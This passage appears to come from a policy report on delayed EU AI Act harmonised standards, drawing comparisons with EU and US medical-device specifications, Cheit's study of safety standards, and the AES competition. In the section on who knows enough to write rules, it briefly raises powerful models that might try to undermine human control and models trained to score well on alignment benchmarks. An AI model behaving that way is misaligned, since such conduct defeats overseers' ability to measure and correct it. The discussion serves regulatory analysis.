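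The protesters had a reasonable objection to the missing vote. Suppose a national body supports the accuracy standard but finds that its formula for false matches is wrong. It would normally expect a correction before publication. Under the shortcut, it must either oppose the whole draft or accept the error until the next version, and by then companies may have built their tests around the wrong formula.

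However, the ordinary process had produced the drafts that the Commission criticised in February, so wide participation did not guarantee quality. Every extra stage also gives companies that dislike a draft another chance to cause the kind of delay that Simcoe measured. The package kept the public enquiry, the stage most open to people outside the committee. This compromise was probably sensible for the less controversial technical content but riskier for the content on bias, where the disagreement is partly about whom the rules should protect.

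There is still little evidence on whether the shortcut worked. Only one of the requested standards had been published by late October 2026, so the six drafts missed the boards' target or came very close to missing it. The drafting group deserves little credit for the published standard, which covers quality management, because it was already about to enter public enquiry when the boards created the group.

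### The decision not to use Article 41

The officials' explanation to lawmakers became public the same week. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*, an article for the news service MLex, that the Commission was not considering common specifications, because it lacked the time and resources.

The high-risk duties were then less than ten months away. The Commission would have had to draft and adopt specifications on subjects that JTC 21 had already worked on for over two years. Article 41 also applied only from 2 August 2026, the day the duties were due to start. The Commission could perhaps have prepared a text before then, but companies would have had almost no time to adapt to the final version.

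The Commission was also short of staff. Seven of its officials followed JTC 21 as observers, two of them less actively, and about a dozen had reviewed the drafts. Writing a standard takes far more work than commenting on one, and these officials were also helping the committee interpret the Act. Moving them to a separate Commission text would have slowed the committee's work.

The Commission explained its decision more fully in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. It said the standards process was valuable because it reflected the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society. It was "not planning to develop common specifications" at that stage but could issue guidance to fill the gaps, and it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026),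 which resulted from the Ombudsman's inquiry, called for more openness.

This was consistent with what the Commission had said since the delay became public. A spokesperson had already mentioned "temporary alternative solutions" in spring 2025, according to Kroet's *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*. CADE Project's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, which summarises Euractiv's reporting, likewise describes plans for non-binding guidelines in place of common specifications.

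Guidance is easier to produce because it needs no vote and the Commission can correct it quickly. But with guidance alone, the face-recognition company would still have had to pay a notified body, while a common specification would have let it assess its own system. Similarly, adamleonsmith recounts that under the EU's radio equipment law, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive notified bodies until cybersecurity standards gained legal recognition in 2025.

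Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications when standards are late, but the Commission promised to reconsider writing them only if finished standards turned out to be inadequate. Under that promise, a committee that delivered nothing would never trigger the fallback. The announcement also removed much of the pressure that a credible government alternative can put on companies holding out for a better text.

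### Sixteen more months

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would postpone the high-risk duties. Companies and member states had complained that it was unclear how to demonstrate conformity without the standards, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The proposal was also part of a wider campaign to cut regulatory burdens and make European companies more competitive, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) traces to February 2025. Late standards were therefore an important reason for the proposed postponement, but some politicians and companies would have wanted one anyway.

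The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays the duties for listed uses, such as biometrics and hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delays the duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover by a year, to 2 August 2028. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for listed uses would have started.

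The regulation's preamble attributes the change to the delayed availability of "standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance", and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. The common specifications were missing because the Commission had decided not to write them. Lawmakers therefore treated the delay as an outside obstacle, even though it was partly the Commission's own choice.

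The case for delay was strongest for biometric systems. The national arrangements for outside assessment were also late, so some companies might have been legally required to obtain an assessment that nobody was yet authorised to carry out. The case was weaker for hiring software, whose providers assess their own systems whether or not there is a standard. They could have documented and defended their tests without one, though this would have been harder. The Commission's spokesperson said in 2025 that standards were not mandatory and that providers could develop high-risk systems without them.

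*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act overregulates high-risk AI, and so criticizes lawmakers for keeping the burdens and only postponing them. People who want the protections sooner can make a similar criticism. The new dates don't resolve the committee's disagreements or supply the missing test methods, and no one involved now faces an imminent deadline.

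The delay can help if someone uses the extra time. The additional 16 months cover most of the gap between the original timetable and one based on average drafting speeds. Lawmakers also chose fixed dates over the Commission's idea of linking the start to the availability of support measures. Fixed dates give companies certainty and prevent a slow committee from automatically postponing the law again. Lawmakers could still vote for another delay, and a second request is easier to imagine now that they have approved one.

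The delay will exempt some products for longer than 16 months. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A program that ranks job applicants for private employers could enter the market in November 2027 and stay exempt for years. Frequent redesigns will bring many AI products under the rules sooner, but the exemption gives companies a reason not to redesign an old system that works badly.

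### What companies could use at the end of 2026

By July 2026 JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was developing 35 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. Most of the documents central to the Act were unfinished. The table combines the data sheet's list with the research service's October 2026 update, which shows one harmonised standard published and the rest in development. The prefix "pr" marks a draft.

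| Subject | Document | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published and cited |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | In development |
| Accuracy of computer vision systems | prEN 18281 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
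| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. That was about three years and five months after the original request. Harmonised standards take an average of 4.4 years from request to citation, so the first AI standard was late for the Act but about a year faster than usual.

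The face-recognition company can use EN 18286 to show that it has proper procedures for designing, testing and correcting its system, but not to show that a given rate of false matches is appropriate. The draft on computer vision comes closest to addressing that question. An earlier version of the Portail Qualité sheet also listed a general draft on accuracy and robustness, but the July 2026 version does not include it among the major projects.

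Some of the guidance will also arrive late. The amending regulation calls for guidelines by 1 August 2027 for companies whose AI products also fall under other safety laws. Guidance on how to monitor AI systems after they are sold is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for AI used in biometrics and hiring. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models and was relying on a code of practice.

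### Could the Commission have drafted in parallel?

The Commission could have started drafting its own specifications after the February 2025 review, while JTC 21 continued working on the standards. But the duties were originally due to start in August 2026, only 18 months later, and the fastest US agencies need roughly that long to write a single rule. A complete set of specifications by that date was therefore unrealistic. Even a complete set would not have saved the original date by itself, because the national authorities and assessment arrangements were also late.

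Article 41 would also have been an obstacle, because in February 2025 no deadline had passed. The amended request then set a new deadline, and the Commission may have had to wait for that one instead. Even after August 2025, the standards organisations could argue that their target of late 2026 was a "reasonable period". The Commission could probably have avoided these difficulties by having its science service develop test methods and publishing them as guidance. If the standards failed, it could have turned the same methods into a common specification.

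The Commission would have needed permission to take over the committee's drafts. Experts who contribute to a European standard assign the exploitation rights to CEN and CENELEC, whose rules also restrict working documents to the bodies that cooperate on the standard. Contributors may reuse their own material only if this doesn't harm the exploitation of the joint work. A government that wants to step in and choose between existing texts, as in Farrell and Simcoe's model, would need to get permission in advance. The Commission could have tried to negotiate this when it requested the standards.

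Writing only a few of the rules looks more promising. Some subjects are slow because nobody yet knows how to write a good test, which would hold up a government author too, but others mainly need a decision. For example, a rule that companies must report false matches for several standard database sizes relies on simple arithmetic and would make sellers' claims much easier to compare. A few officials with outside experts could plausibly have drafted two or three such rules between February 2025 and December 2027. The EU would have wasted some staff time if JTC 21 delivered good standards in time, but if it didn't, companies would have had at least part of what they needed.

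The Commission still faces a similar choice. CADE Project reports that the standards organisations expected several standards only by April 2027. At the 2026 average of 0.7 years for citation, a standard delivered that month would gain legal effect around mid-December, just after the duties for biometrics and hiring begin. If the Commission rejected the standard, it would have less than eight months to write a common specification, consult on it and win the vote before the duties begin. To meet that deadline, it would need to start drafting before it knows whether the standards are good enough.

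## What happened when medical device regulators wrote the specifications?

The EU and the United States have both made public authorities write technical specifications for medical devices, so this field offers unusually direct evidence of how that approach works. The European Commission has set detailed requirements for tests on donated blood since 2002, building on rules that national authorities already had. Its later specifications were harder to produce, and one arrived two and a half years after its original due date. In the United States, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the much bigger task in 1976 of writing a compulsory standard for each of several hundred types of device. After 14 years the agency had not finished any, and Congress changed the system.

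### Tests on donated blood

Blood services test donations for viruses such as HIV and hepatitis C. A patient may catch an infection that the test misses, while a false alarm wastes a donation and worries a healthy donor. The EU's 1998 law on in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples from the human body) left most technical detail to harmonised standards but provided for "common technical specifications" for the riskiest tests.

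According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision on common technical specifications for in vitro-diagnostic medical devices* (2002), this exception followed the practice of some member states, whose authorities were already adopting specifications for tests that protect the blood supply and organ donations. Scientific experts from "various interested parties" helped to draft the EU version.

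The decision covers tests for HIV, hepatitis B, C and D, the virus HTLV, and the main blood groups. It defines two kinds of accuracy and sets a minimum for each. Specificity, the share of uninfected samples that test negative, must normally be at least 99.5% on blood donations. Sensitivity is the share of infected samples that test positive. A test for screening donations must detect every infected sample in its evaluation, except that a new test for one hepatitis B marker need only perform at least as well as an established one.

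At the minimum specificity, a blood service that tests 100,000 uninfected donations gets 500 false alarms. A test that meets the rule on infected samples by detecting all 400 could still miss up to about 0.75% of infections in general use, at 95% confidence. Even so, the regulators chose to accept more wasted blood in order to prevent infections. Article 15 of the AI Act leaves the same kind of choice between errors to the company that sells a face-recognition system.

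Much of the decision specifies which samples count. Donations must be consecutive and unselected and come from at least two centres, and the manufacturer may not exclude first-time donors. These rules prevent some easy ways of making a weak test look good. For example, regular donors have passed earlier screening, so a sample of them alone would probably contain fewer difficult cases. The evaluation must also use a population equivalent to Europe's, and the infected samples must reflect different stages of disease and different genetic types of the virus. Tests for home use must be as accurate as professional ones, and ordinary users must carry out the relevant parts of the evaluation.

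Manufacturers must follow these specifications unless they can justify using a solution that is at least equivalent.

The European Commission has updated the specifications several times. *Commission Decision 2009/108/EC* (2009) revised them because tests had become more sensitive, and the Commission's 2019 revision again cited scientific and technological progress. This record shows that a government can write measurable requirements and maintain them for two decades, at least for a short list of products. It doesn't prove that the specifications made blood safer than a consensus standard would have.

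There is little to compare this with outside medical devices. EU laws on batteries, machinery, fertilisers and AI also let the Commission write specifications when standards are missing, but by July 2024 it had not used that power under any of them, according to the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on standardisation for medical devices* (2024).

### A broader power than the AI Act gives

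In 2017 the EU replaced its older device laws with two regulations, one on medical devices and one on diagnostics. Article 9 of each lets the Commission adopt common specifications where no harmonised standards exist, where the relevant ones "are not sufficient", or where "there is a need to address public health concerns" (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2017/746*, 2017).

Article 9 lets the Commission start drafting immediately, whereas Article 41 of the AI Act makes it wait for a standardisation request to fail. The Commission can also act when it judges a standard already cited in the Official Journal too weak, or when there is a public health concern, regardless of what standards exist. Article 9 doesn't require the Commission to repeal its specifications once a harmonised standard arrives, so manufacturers have more reason to invest in following them.

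The procedure is otherwise similar. The Commission consults the Medical Device Coordination Group and then needs a weighted majority in a committee of member states. BSI's *Are you aware of Common Specifications* points out that the regulations don't describe how the drafting should work, although the Commission should consult stakeholders and take existing standards into account.

As under the AI Act, a manufacturer that departs from a common specification must show that its own solution is equivalent. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, calls such proof practically impossible and complains that the Commission has almost full discretion to tighten requirements. The complaint about proof seems too strong for blood tests, where a manufacturer can compare error rates directly. It is more convincing where a specification prescribes a procedure, because there may be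 no number to compare. Notified bodies, the outside assessors, must consider the specifications in their checks even if the manufacturer doesn't claim to follow them.

EU lawmakers ordered the Commission to write specifications for two subjects and gave it a deadline: the reprocessing of single-use devices, and a group of products that resemble medical devices but have no medical purpose.

### Three sets of specifications under the new laws

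By July 2024 the Commission had adopted three sets of common specifications under the 2017 regulations. It was responsible for the text of all three, and it consulted the coordination group and obtained the committee's approval. None of them identifies the people who did the technical drafting.

| | Reprocessing of single-use devices (2020/1207) | High-risk diagnostics (2022/1107) | Products without a medical purpose (2022/2346) |
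|---|---|---|---|
| Due date | 26 May 2020, later 26 May 2021 | None | 26 May 2020, later 26 May 2021 |
| Draft | July 2019 | February 2022 | January 2022 |
| Adoption | 19 August 2020 | 4 July 2022 | 1 December 2022 |
| Time since the 2017 laws | 3 years 4 months | 5 years 3 months | 5 years 8 months |
| Example of a requirement | Discard a device after a set number of cycles | Evaluate hepatitis C tests on genotypes 1 to 6 | Run a clinical investigation if the only existing results come from medical devices |

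Some hospitals reprocess single-use medical devices, which means they clean and sterilise them to use again. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1207* (2020) requires the hospital to set the maximum number of times it can reprocess a device while keeping it as safe and effective as a new one. The hospital must discard the device after that many cycles, and a cycle counts even if nobody has used the device since the previous one.

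The Commission prescribed how the hospital should set and defend a limit, through a technical assessment, validation of every step and records that it must keep for ten years after the last reuse. The Commission could hardly have set the limit itself, since a limit that suits one instrument may be far too high for another. A government can therefore write a specification and still leave the key figure to whoever has to comply. A government text on AI accuracy could end up doing the same if the systems it covers differ too much for a single figure.

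The Commission published its draft specifications for reprocessing single-use devices in July 2019, as Mulero reported in *EC Offers Specifications for Reprocessing Single-use Devices Under MDR* (2019). Industry groups objected to many provisions and questioned the legal basis for some, according to Mulero's *Industry Criticizes EC’s Specifications for Reprocessing Single-use Devices under EU MDR* (2019). The Commission adopted the specifications 13 months after publishing the draft. It missed the original deadline by almost three months but met the later one, which the European Parliament and Council had set in their *Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on medical devices* (2020) because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

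Lawmakers also required hospitals to follow any relevant harmonised standards and national rules if the Commission missed its deadline, as Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR* shows. A missing specification would therefore have caused some confusion but left no gap in the law.

The practical effect is limited, because most member states don't allow reprocessing at all, according to Gesundheit Österreich's *Study on the implementation of Article 17*. In those that do, the requirements may be too strict for many hospitals. Dan Vukelich, president of a trade association for commercial reprocessors, said in Citeline's *Good News For Commercial Reprocessors In Commission’s Draft Implementing Act On SUDs* that most EU hospitals were not equipped to meet the draft's requirements. His members stood to gain the work that hospitals gave up, so he is not a neutral source, but his claim is plausible because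 the draft set one demanding procedure for institutions of very different sizes.

The Commission had its easiest start with high-risk diagnostics, because the 2002 blood-test specifications already covered much of the subject. It cited both the lack of standards and public health as grounds for acting, according to EU Monitor's *Implementing regulation 2022/1107* (2022). It considered the old requirements and updated them where necessary. The new specifications cover 12 groups of tests, including tests for the virus that causes COVID-19.

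Bristows' *European Commission consults on draft common specifications* (2022) gives 9 March 2022 as the end of the consultation, and the Commission adopted the final text less than four months later. That was quick, but as Citeline's *Here At Last* noted, it was still about six weeks after the new diagnostics law took effect. The delay did little harm because manufacturers had until July 2024 to comply, and in the meantime a test that met the 2002 specifications kept its presumption of conformity. SARS-CoV-2 tests had no earlier specifications to fall back on, and the Commission adopted requirements for them about two and a half years after the virus appeared.

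The main dispute was about rare samples. Hepatitis C has several genetic types, and the draft required manufacturers to evaluate their tests on genotypes 1 to 6. MedTech Dive reported that MedTech Europe, a trade group, called some early-infection samples of genotype 6 "apparently impossible" to obtain and said genotypes 4 and 5 seemed to be unavailable. The trade group wanted the Commission to require genotypes 1 to 3 and make the others optional. The Commission kept all six but let manufacturers justify leaving out a genotype they could not obtain.

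This was a sensible solution. A test that fails on genotype 6 endangers people who receive blood infected with it, however few they are, but a requirement that manufacturers can't meet would take useful tests off the market. The final text requires manufacturers to look for the samples and explain any gap. AI developers face a similar difficulty when they have few test images of a small ethnic group, and the same rule could work for them.

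In August 2024 the European Commission circulated a draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2024), that would extend the specifications to seven more groups of tests, including those for malaria parasites, dengue and Zika. It would also clarify some existing requirements based on experience using them. The 2022 text therefore needed clarification within about two years, even though much of it rested on two decades of practice.

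**Products without a medical purpose.** Coloured contact lenses, dermal fillers, liposuction equipment and hair-removal lasers can injure people in much the same ways medical devices can. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) extended device law to these products, but only once the Commission's specifications for them applied, so any delay by the Commission kept them outside the new rules for longer.

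The Commission missed even the extended due date by 18 months. The specifications applied from 22 June 2023, according to the British Department of Health and Social Care's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2023). The pandemic can explain only part of the delay, because the Commission's work on the device laws was already delayed before COVID-19, as Denoon, Hill and colleagues noted in *European Commission publishes Common Specifications for the reprocessing of single use devices*.

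The subject was also hard. The draft in the European Commission's *Common specifications for the groups of products without an intended medical purpose* (2022) covers six groups of products, from contact lenses to equipment that stimulates the brain with electric currents or magnetic fields. The Commission had too little information to write specifications for sunbeds and some items that people place in or on the eye. The draft's general method for managing risk follows ISO 14971, the consensus standard that makers of medical devices already use.

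The draft also called for new clinical investigations where all the available results came from medical devices. A filler that repairs facial damage has a medical benefit to weigh against its risks, but a cosmetic filler has none, so evidence about the first may not show whether the second is acceptable. Because investigations take years, the draft gave some products already on sale up to three years to comply. In 2023 the European Commission was already preparing changes to the transition periods (*Amending Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2346 as regards the transitional provisions*).

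These products show the risk of delaying a law's protections until its technical documents are ready, as the Commission first proposed for the AI Act's high-risk duties. Under the device law, the Commission controlled the missing document and was legally required to produce it, yet the protections still started three years after the original due date. Lawmakers had a good reason to insist on fixed dates for AI.

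The Commission adopted the three texts between 3.3 and 5.7 years after the 2017 laws, compared with an average of 6.1 years for a harmonised standard. The government route was therefore somewhat faster at best, and the comparison is rough because the Commission probably didn't start drafting all three in April 2017. The Commission has also cited dozens of harmonised standards under the two regulations, so consensus bodies still write most of the detail, even though the Commission has a broad power to write it itself.

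Some people would like the Commission to use the power more. Tom Melvin, who teaches medical device regulation at Trinity College Dublin, suggested in Medtech Insight's *Common Specifications* that specifications on clinical evidence could give companies much-needed clarity.

### The American plan for hundreds of standards

The US Medical Device Amendments of 1976 divided devices into three classes. Simple products such as bandages went into class I and had to meet general rules on manufacturing and labelling. Class III, which includes pacemakers, required FDA approval before sale. Class II was for medium-risk devices that needed more than the general rules and were understood well enough to write performance standards for them. The FDA was supposed to write those standards, and manufacturers would have to follow them.

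Expert panels advised the FDA on classification, and hundreds of device types ended up in class II. For each one, the agency had to announce that it planned a standard and let manufacturers ask for a different class. It then had to invite outsiders to submit an existing standard or offer to write one. It could publish a proposal only after these steps, and then had to consider comments before issuing a final rule. At ten standards a year, the FDA would have needed 50 years to cover 500 device types, not counting revisions.

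By 1990 the FDA had completed no standards under this procedure, though it did enforce standards for X-ray equipment and lasers under a separate radiation law. Class II devices reached the market anyway. A manufacturer usually had to show that its device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and this comparison took the place of a standard.

The substitute kept products available, but it made older devices the benchmark whether or not anyone had shown they worked well. Congress had promised patients a specific standard for each medium-risk device. Patients got a much looser check instead, though Congress never voted to lower the protection. Lawmakers who rely on government specifications therefore need a realistic estimate of how many the agency can write.

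The best-known standard came later and dealt with a simple hazard. Electrode lead wires connect a patient to equipment such as a heart monitor. Some ended in bare metal pins that fitted into a power cord or wall socket, and patients, including children, were burned or killed when someone plugged the wires into one. In 1997 the FDA issued a mandatory performance standard to prevent this. The fix was cheap, and a technician could check a connector in minutes. Even so, the FDA used an existing test, requiring connectors to comply with a clause of the IEC's general safety standard for medical electrical equipment.

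### Special controls and recognised standards

The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 replaced the general reliance on performance standards for class II devices with "special controls", which can include a performance standard, monitoring after sale, patient registries, guidance and other measures. The FDA can now write a short list of requirements for a type of device when it classifies that type, and no longer has to complete a full standard first.

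The Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997 then let the FDA recognise consensus standards. The agency publishes a notice that it accepts all or part of a standard, and a manufacturer can then declare that its device conforms instead of justifying its own test method. The FDA now recognises well over a thousand standards and has written a handful of performance standards itself.

Partial recognition is especially useful because it gives the FDA some control over a standard's content without making the agency redraft the whole document. If a committee has agreed on a good way to measure an error rate but a weak limit for it, the FDA can accept the measurement method and ask for better performance.

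FDA recognition is also faster than citation in Europe. Under a 2016 law, the FDA must respond within 60 days to a request to recognise a standard, whereas citation takes an average of 0.7 years. But this comparison overstates the FDA's advantage, because recognition has a weaker legal effect than citation. The FDA reviews most new class II devices before sale and can ask for more evidence if a standard misses something.

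A weak standard could do more damage under the AI Act, because citation creates a presumption of conformity and many providers assess their own systems. The Commission therefore has a reason to check standards more slowly and carefully than the FDA does.

### How the FDA divides the work on AI

The FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, many of which analyse medical images, without a compulsory performance standard for each type. Recognised consensus standards cover general subjects such as risk management and software development. Special controls set requirements for particular types of device, and FDA guidance deals with questions that standards committees haven't settled.

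In 2018, the FDA authorised software that checks retinal photographs of people with diabetes for eye disease. The special controls for this type of device require clinical testing that measures sensitivity and specificity under the expected conditions of use, but they don't set a minimum for either. The agency judges whether the results are good enough when it reviews each product, so it can respond to new evidence without changing the rule. But a company can't tell from the rule alone what results it needs.

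Developers often want to retrain an AI model after it goes on sale, but a significant change to a device normally requires a new FDA review. A company that had to repeat the review for every update might leave a known weakness in place for months. If it could retrain freely, though, patients might end up with a model that the agency never assessed.

The FDA's answer is a predetermined change control plan, which the company includes in its original submission for the device. The agency's guidance, final since December 2024, recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission.

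Suppose the maker of the retina software wants it to work with a new camera. Its plan could specify how many photographs it will collect, which patients they will come from and how accurate the retrained model must be. The company could release the update if the model reached the agreed accuracy; otherwise, the old version would stay in use. The company proposes the numbers because it knows the product, and the FDA decides whether they are strict enough.

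The guidance isn't binding, yet it took more than five and a half years from the first discussion paper to the final text. The FDA published the basic idea in that paper in April 2019, Congress gave the agency explicit authority over such plans in December 2022, and a draft followed in April 2023. The Commission needed about as long for products without a medical purpose. But companies could read the FDA's thinking from 2019 onward and prepare for it, which they can't do with a committee's unpublished draft.

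The EU may adopt the same method. The Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform the device laws would let notified bodies agree on such plans with manufacturers, according to *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The proposal still needed Parliament's approval when the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described it in March 2026.

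### What carries over to AI

The Commission wrote its blood-test specifications under favourable conditions. Each covers a narrow group of products that test for the same thing. A donor either has HIV or doesn't, and laboratories can usually confirm which with further tests. Doctors also broadly agree on whether a false positive or a false negative does more harm.

Face recognition comes fairly close to this. The person in a photograph has one true identity, so testers can count how often the system gets it wrong. An EU specification could borrow much of its structure from the 2002 decision and require unselected images from at least two real sites, a population that resembles Europe's, and a limit on false matches per search. People would still disagree about the limit, particularly for police use, but they could all measure whether a system met it.

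Hiring software is much less suited to this kind of specification. An employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed, so testers have no complete set of right answers to check the rankings against. A government could still require certain records or comparisons between groups, but it could not copy the 99.5% rule, because hiring has no agreed equivalent of an uninfected sample.

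Blood tests also have reference materials, which are samples with known content that different laboratories can use. The 2002 decision defines the detection limit of some virus tests using these materials, such as those of the World Health Organization. Publishing the details does little harm, because a test kit can't be trained on them. An AI developer, though, could train its model on published test images, and the model would then score well without being accurate on new faces. A government that wrote an AI specification would probably have to publish the method but keep the test images secret and replace them regularly, which would require permanent staff and money as well as a drafting team.

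The Commission had a duty, a deadline and a broad legal power, but it still could not write a specification for sunbeds because it did not have enough information about them. This suggests that for AI subjects with no reliable test, transferring the job from a committee to the government would not solve the problem.

Regulators may also revise their requirements too slowly for AI. The Commission gave manufacturers two years to adapt to its 2022 diagnostics requirements, which is reasonable for a test that may stay on sale for a decade. A company may replace an AI model several times in that period. Fixed requirements suit the parts of AI testing that change slowly, such as how to count errors or select a population. For the model itself, the FDA's approach of agreeing with a company in advance on how it will test updates looks more practical.

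Capacity was the more serious limit in both places. The FDA could not write hundreds of standards, and the Commission produced three sets in seven years. Legal deadlines did not solve this. The Commission missed its deadline for cosmetic products with no obvious consequence for itself, while people who used the products went without the new protections. Lawmakers who order specifications for AI should order only a few and decide what applies if one is late, as lawmakers did for reprocessing.

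A specification is of little use if nobody can check products against it. When the 2017 device laws took effect, the EU had very few notified bodies to assess products, which delayed certification, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Lawmakers repeatedly extended the transition periods, and some now run until the end of 2029. The Commission's specifications for cosmetic products added to the demand for notified bodies. A government that writes rules for biometric AI would need to prepare assessors at the same time, or companies could wait years for someone to confirm that they comply.

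## Who knows enough to write a good rule?

No single group knows enough to write good technical rules for frontier AI. The companies know most about how their models work, but even they can't reliably predict how the models will fail. Few people have practice turning such failures into requirements that an outsider can check. A government doesn't need to have all this knowledge itself. In cryptography, the US government has let outsiders propose and attack designs and has then chosen between them. But a government needs enough expertise to choose well, and for frontier AI it also needs evidence that companies mostly keep private.

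### What a rule-writer has to know

A good accuracy rule for face recognition needs three kinds of knowledge, which different people hold. The company's engineers know how the matching threshold works and which images they used for training. Police officers and people the system has misidentified know how it fails in use, for example when the light is poor or an operator trusts a match too readily. Staff at a testing laboratory may know little about either subject, but they can tell that two testers will interpret a phrase like "suitable data" differently.

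The companies that develop frontier AI hold most of the knowledge of how it works, including their training methods and unreleased models. Outside researchers can study open-weight models, which anyone can download, but these may differ from the most capable ones. Knowledge of failures is more scattered. Companies can examine their own usage records, while users and security researchers each see a few incidents. If a model fails while only the company is using it, outsiders may never hear about it.

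The scarcest knowledge is how to write a requirement that can be checked. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but training may have just taught the model to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra, who works for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR but was writing in a personal capacity, also finds most company safety claims too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence before people concentrate on auditing compliance.

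If Cotra is right, a consensus committee and a government office would lack the same measurements. The knowledge gap is smaller for simpler duties, such as keeping records or reporting incidents, where the rule writer mainly needs to know what companies can do and what inspectors can check.

### Four hazards with two sets of rules

The most direct comparison of private and public rule-writing is several decades old. In *Setting Safety Standards*, Cheit (1990) looked for hazards for which an American agency and a private body had each written a rule. Such pairs are rare, and Cheit settled on four.

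| Hazard | Private author | Government author |
|---|---|---|
| Woodstoves | UL | Consumer Product Safety Commission |
| Gas space heaters | A committee under the American Gas Association Laboratories | Consumer Product Safety Commission |
| Fires on aircraft | National Fire Protection Association | Federal Aviation Administration |
| Explosions in grain elevators | National Fire Protection Association | OSHA |

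Cheit studied documents and carried out 72 detailed interviews in 1984 and 1985. Cheit wanted to see how well the private route could work, so the study covered only private bodies with good reputations and left out trade associations, the least trusted type. The results therefore probably make private standards look better than they generally are. The woodstove pair is also a weak comparison, because UL wrote a full product standard and the agency only added a rule on labels.

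Cheit partly confirmed the usual view about strictness. The government's rules tended to be stricter and were more likely to go too far, but the private committees were sometimes stricter than expected. Both tendencies appear in the case of grain elevators, the tall buildings where companies store and move grain. Grain dust in the air can explode, and 273 explosions in the American industry killed 146 people from 1976 to 1987.

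A grain elevator operator can reduce the danger of an explosion by removing sources of ignition, such as overheated bearings, or by cleaning up the dust. The private standard relied on controlling ignition and left out dust control, which the industry didn't want anyone to regulate. This omission was serious because investigators in two surveys couldn't identify the source of ignition in over half of the explosions, and a layer of dust a hundredth of an inch thick is enough to spread the flames from a small explosion through the building. OSHA took almost ten years to write a rule on dust. Cheit judged the rule worthwhile despite weak data on its costs and benefits.

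But the private committee had written its first standard more than fifty years before OSHA considered the subject. Its purely technical provisions were strict, and a few would have looked unreasonable if judged as government rules. Cheit attributes the strictness to the engineers, who had more influence over technical details than over how managers ran their businesses.

Cheit doesn't judge either the private bodies or the government agencies to be better informed overall. Engineers dominated most of the private bodies, while lawyers had a leading role in the agencies, and the two professions noticed different problems. Private bodies were reluctant to address consumers' misuse of products, apparently because they worried about legal liability. Agencies were more willing to require unproven technology or interfere with management. The private bodies probably understood the equipment better,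 but they also had reasons to leave out some of what they knew about how it failed.

The private bodies kept their rules more up to date. They tended to act early and revise their standards over time, while agencies often acted after a disaster and wrote what Cheit calls a "one-shot" standard. Staffing may explain part of the difference. UL had 3,107 employees and about 520 standards in 1984. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had 21 active standards that year, many of them from older laws, and 459 employees in 1988. Governments can keep rules current too, as the European Commission has done by repeatedly updating its blood-test specifications.

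Four cases from the 1980s can't settle whether government or private rules suit AI better, and each side may have adjusted its rules to avoid overlapping with the other's. Still, Cheit's advice to look for "holes" in private standards seems useful. A committee of AI companies might write demanding methods for testing a model but leave out when a company must stop training it, much as the grain committee covered bearings but not dust.

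### Letting outsiders attack the drafts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used public competitions to write cryptography standards without designing the cryptography. In 1997 it needed to replace the government's 20-year-old encryption standard, whose keys were so short that a purpose-built machine found one in under three days in 1998. Some cryptographers had also distrusted the old standard from the start because the government kept secret the reasons for parts of its design.

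This time NIST published its requirements, including the key sizes, and invited anyone in the world to submit a design. It accepted 15 candidates in 1998. Cryptographers then tried to break them and published their results, and NIST reduced the field to five in 1999. In 2000 it chose Rijndael, a design by two Belgian cryptographers, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. The government therefore wrote the specification for the world's most widely used encryption standard, but the technical content came from outside the government and from another country.

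The AES competition also used the rivalry that slows down committees. A team could improve its chances only by submitting a strong design or finding flaws in the others, and both helped NIST. Unlike a company in Farrell and Simcoe's model, a team could not win by holding out.

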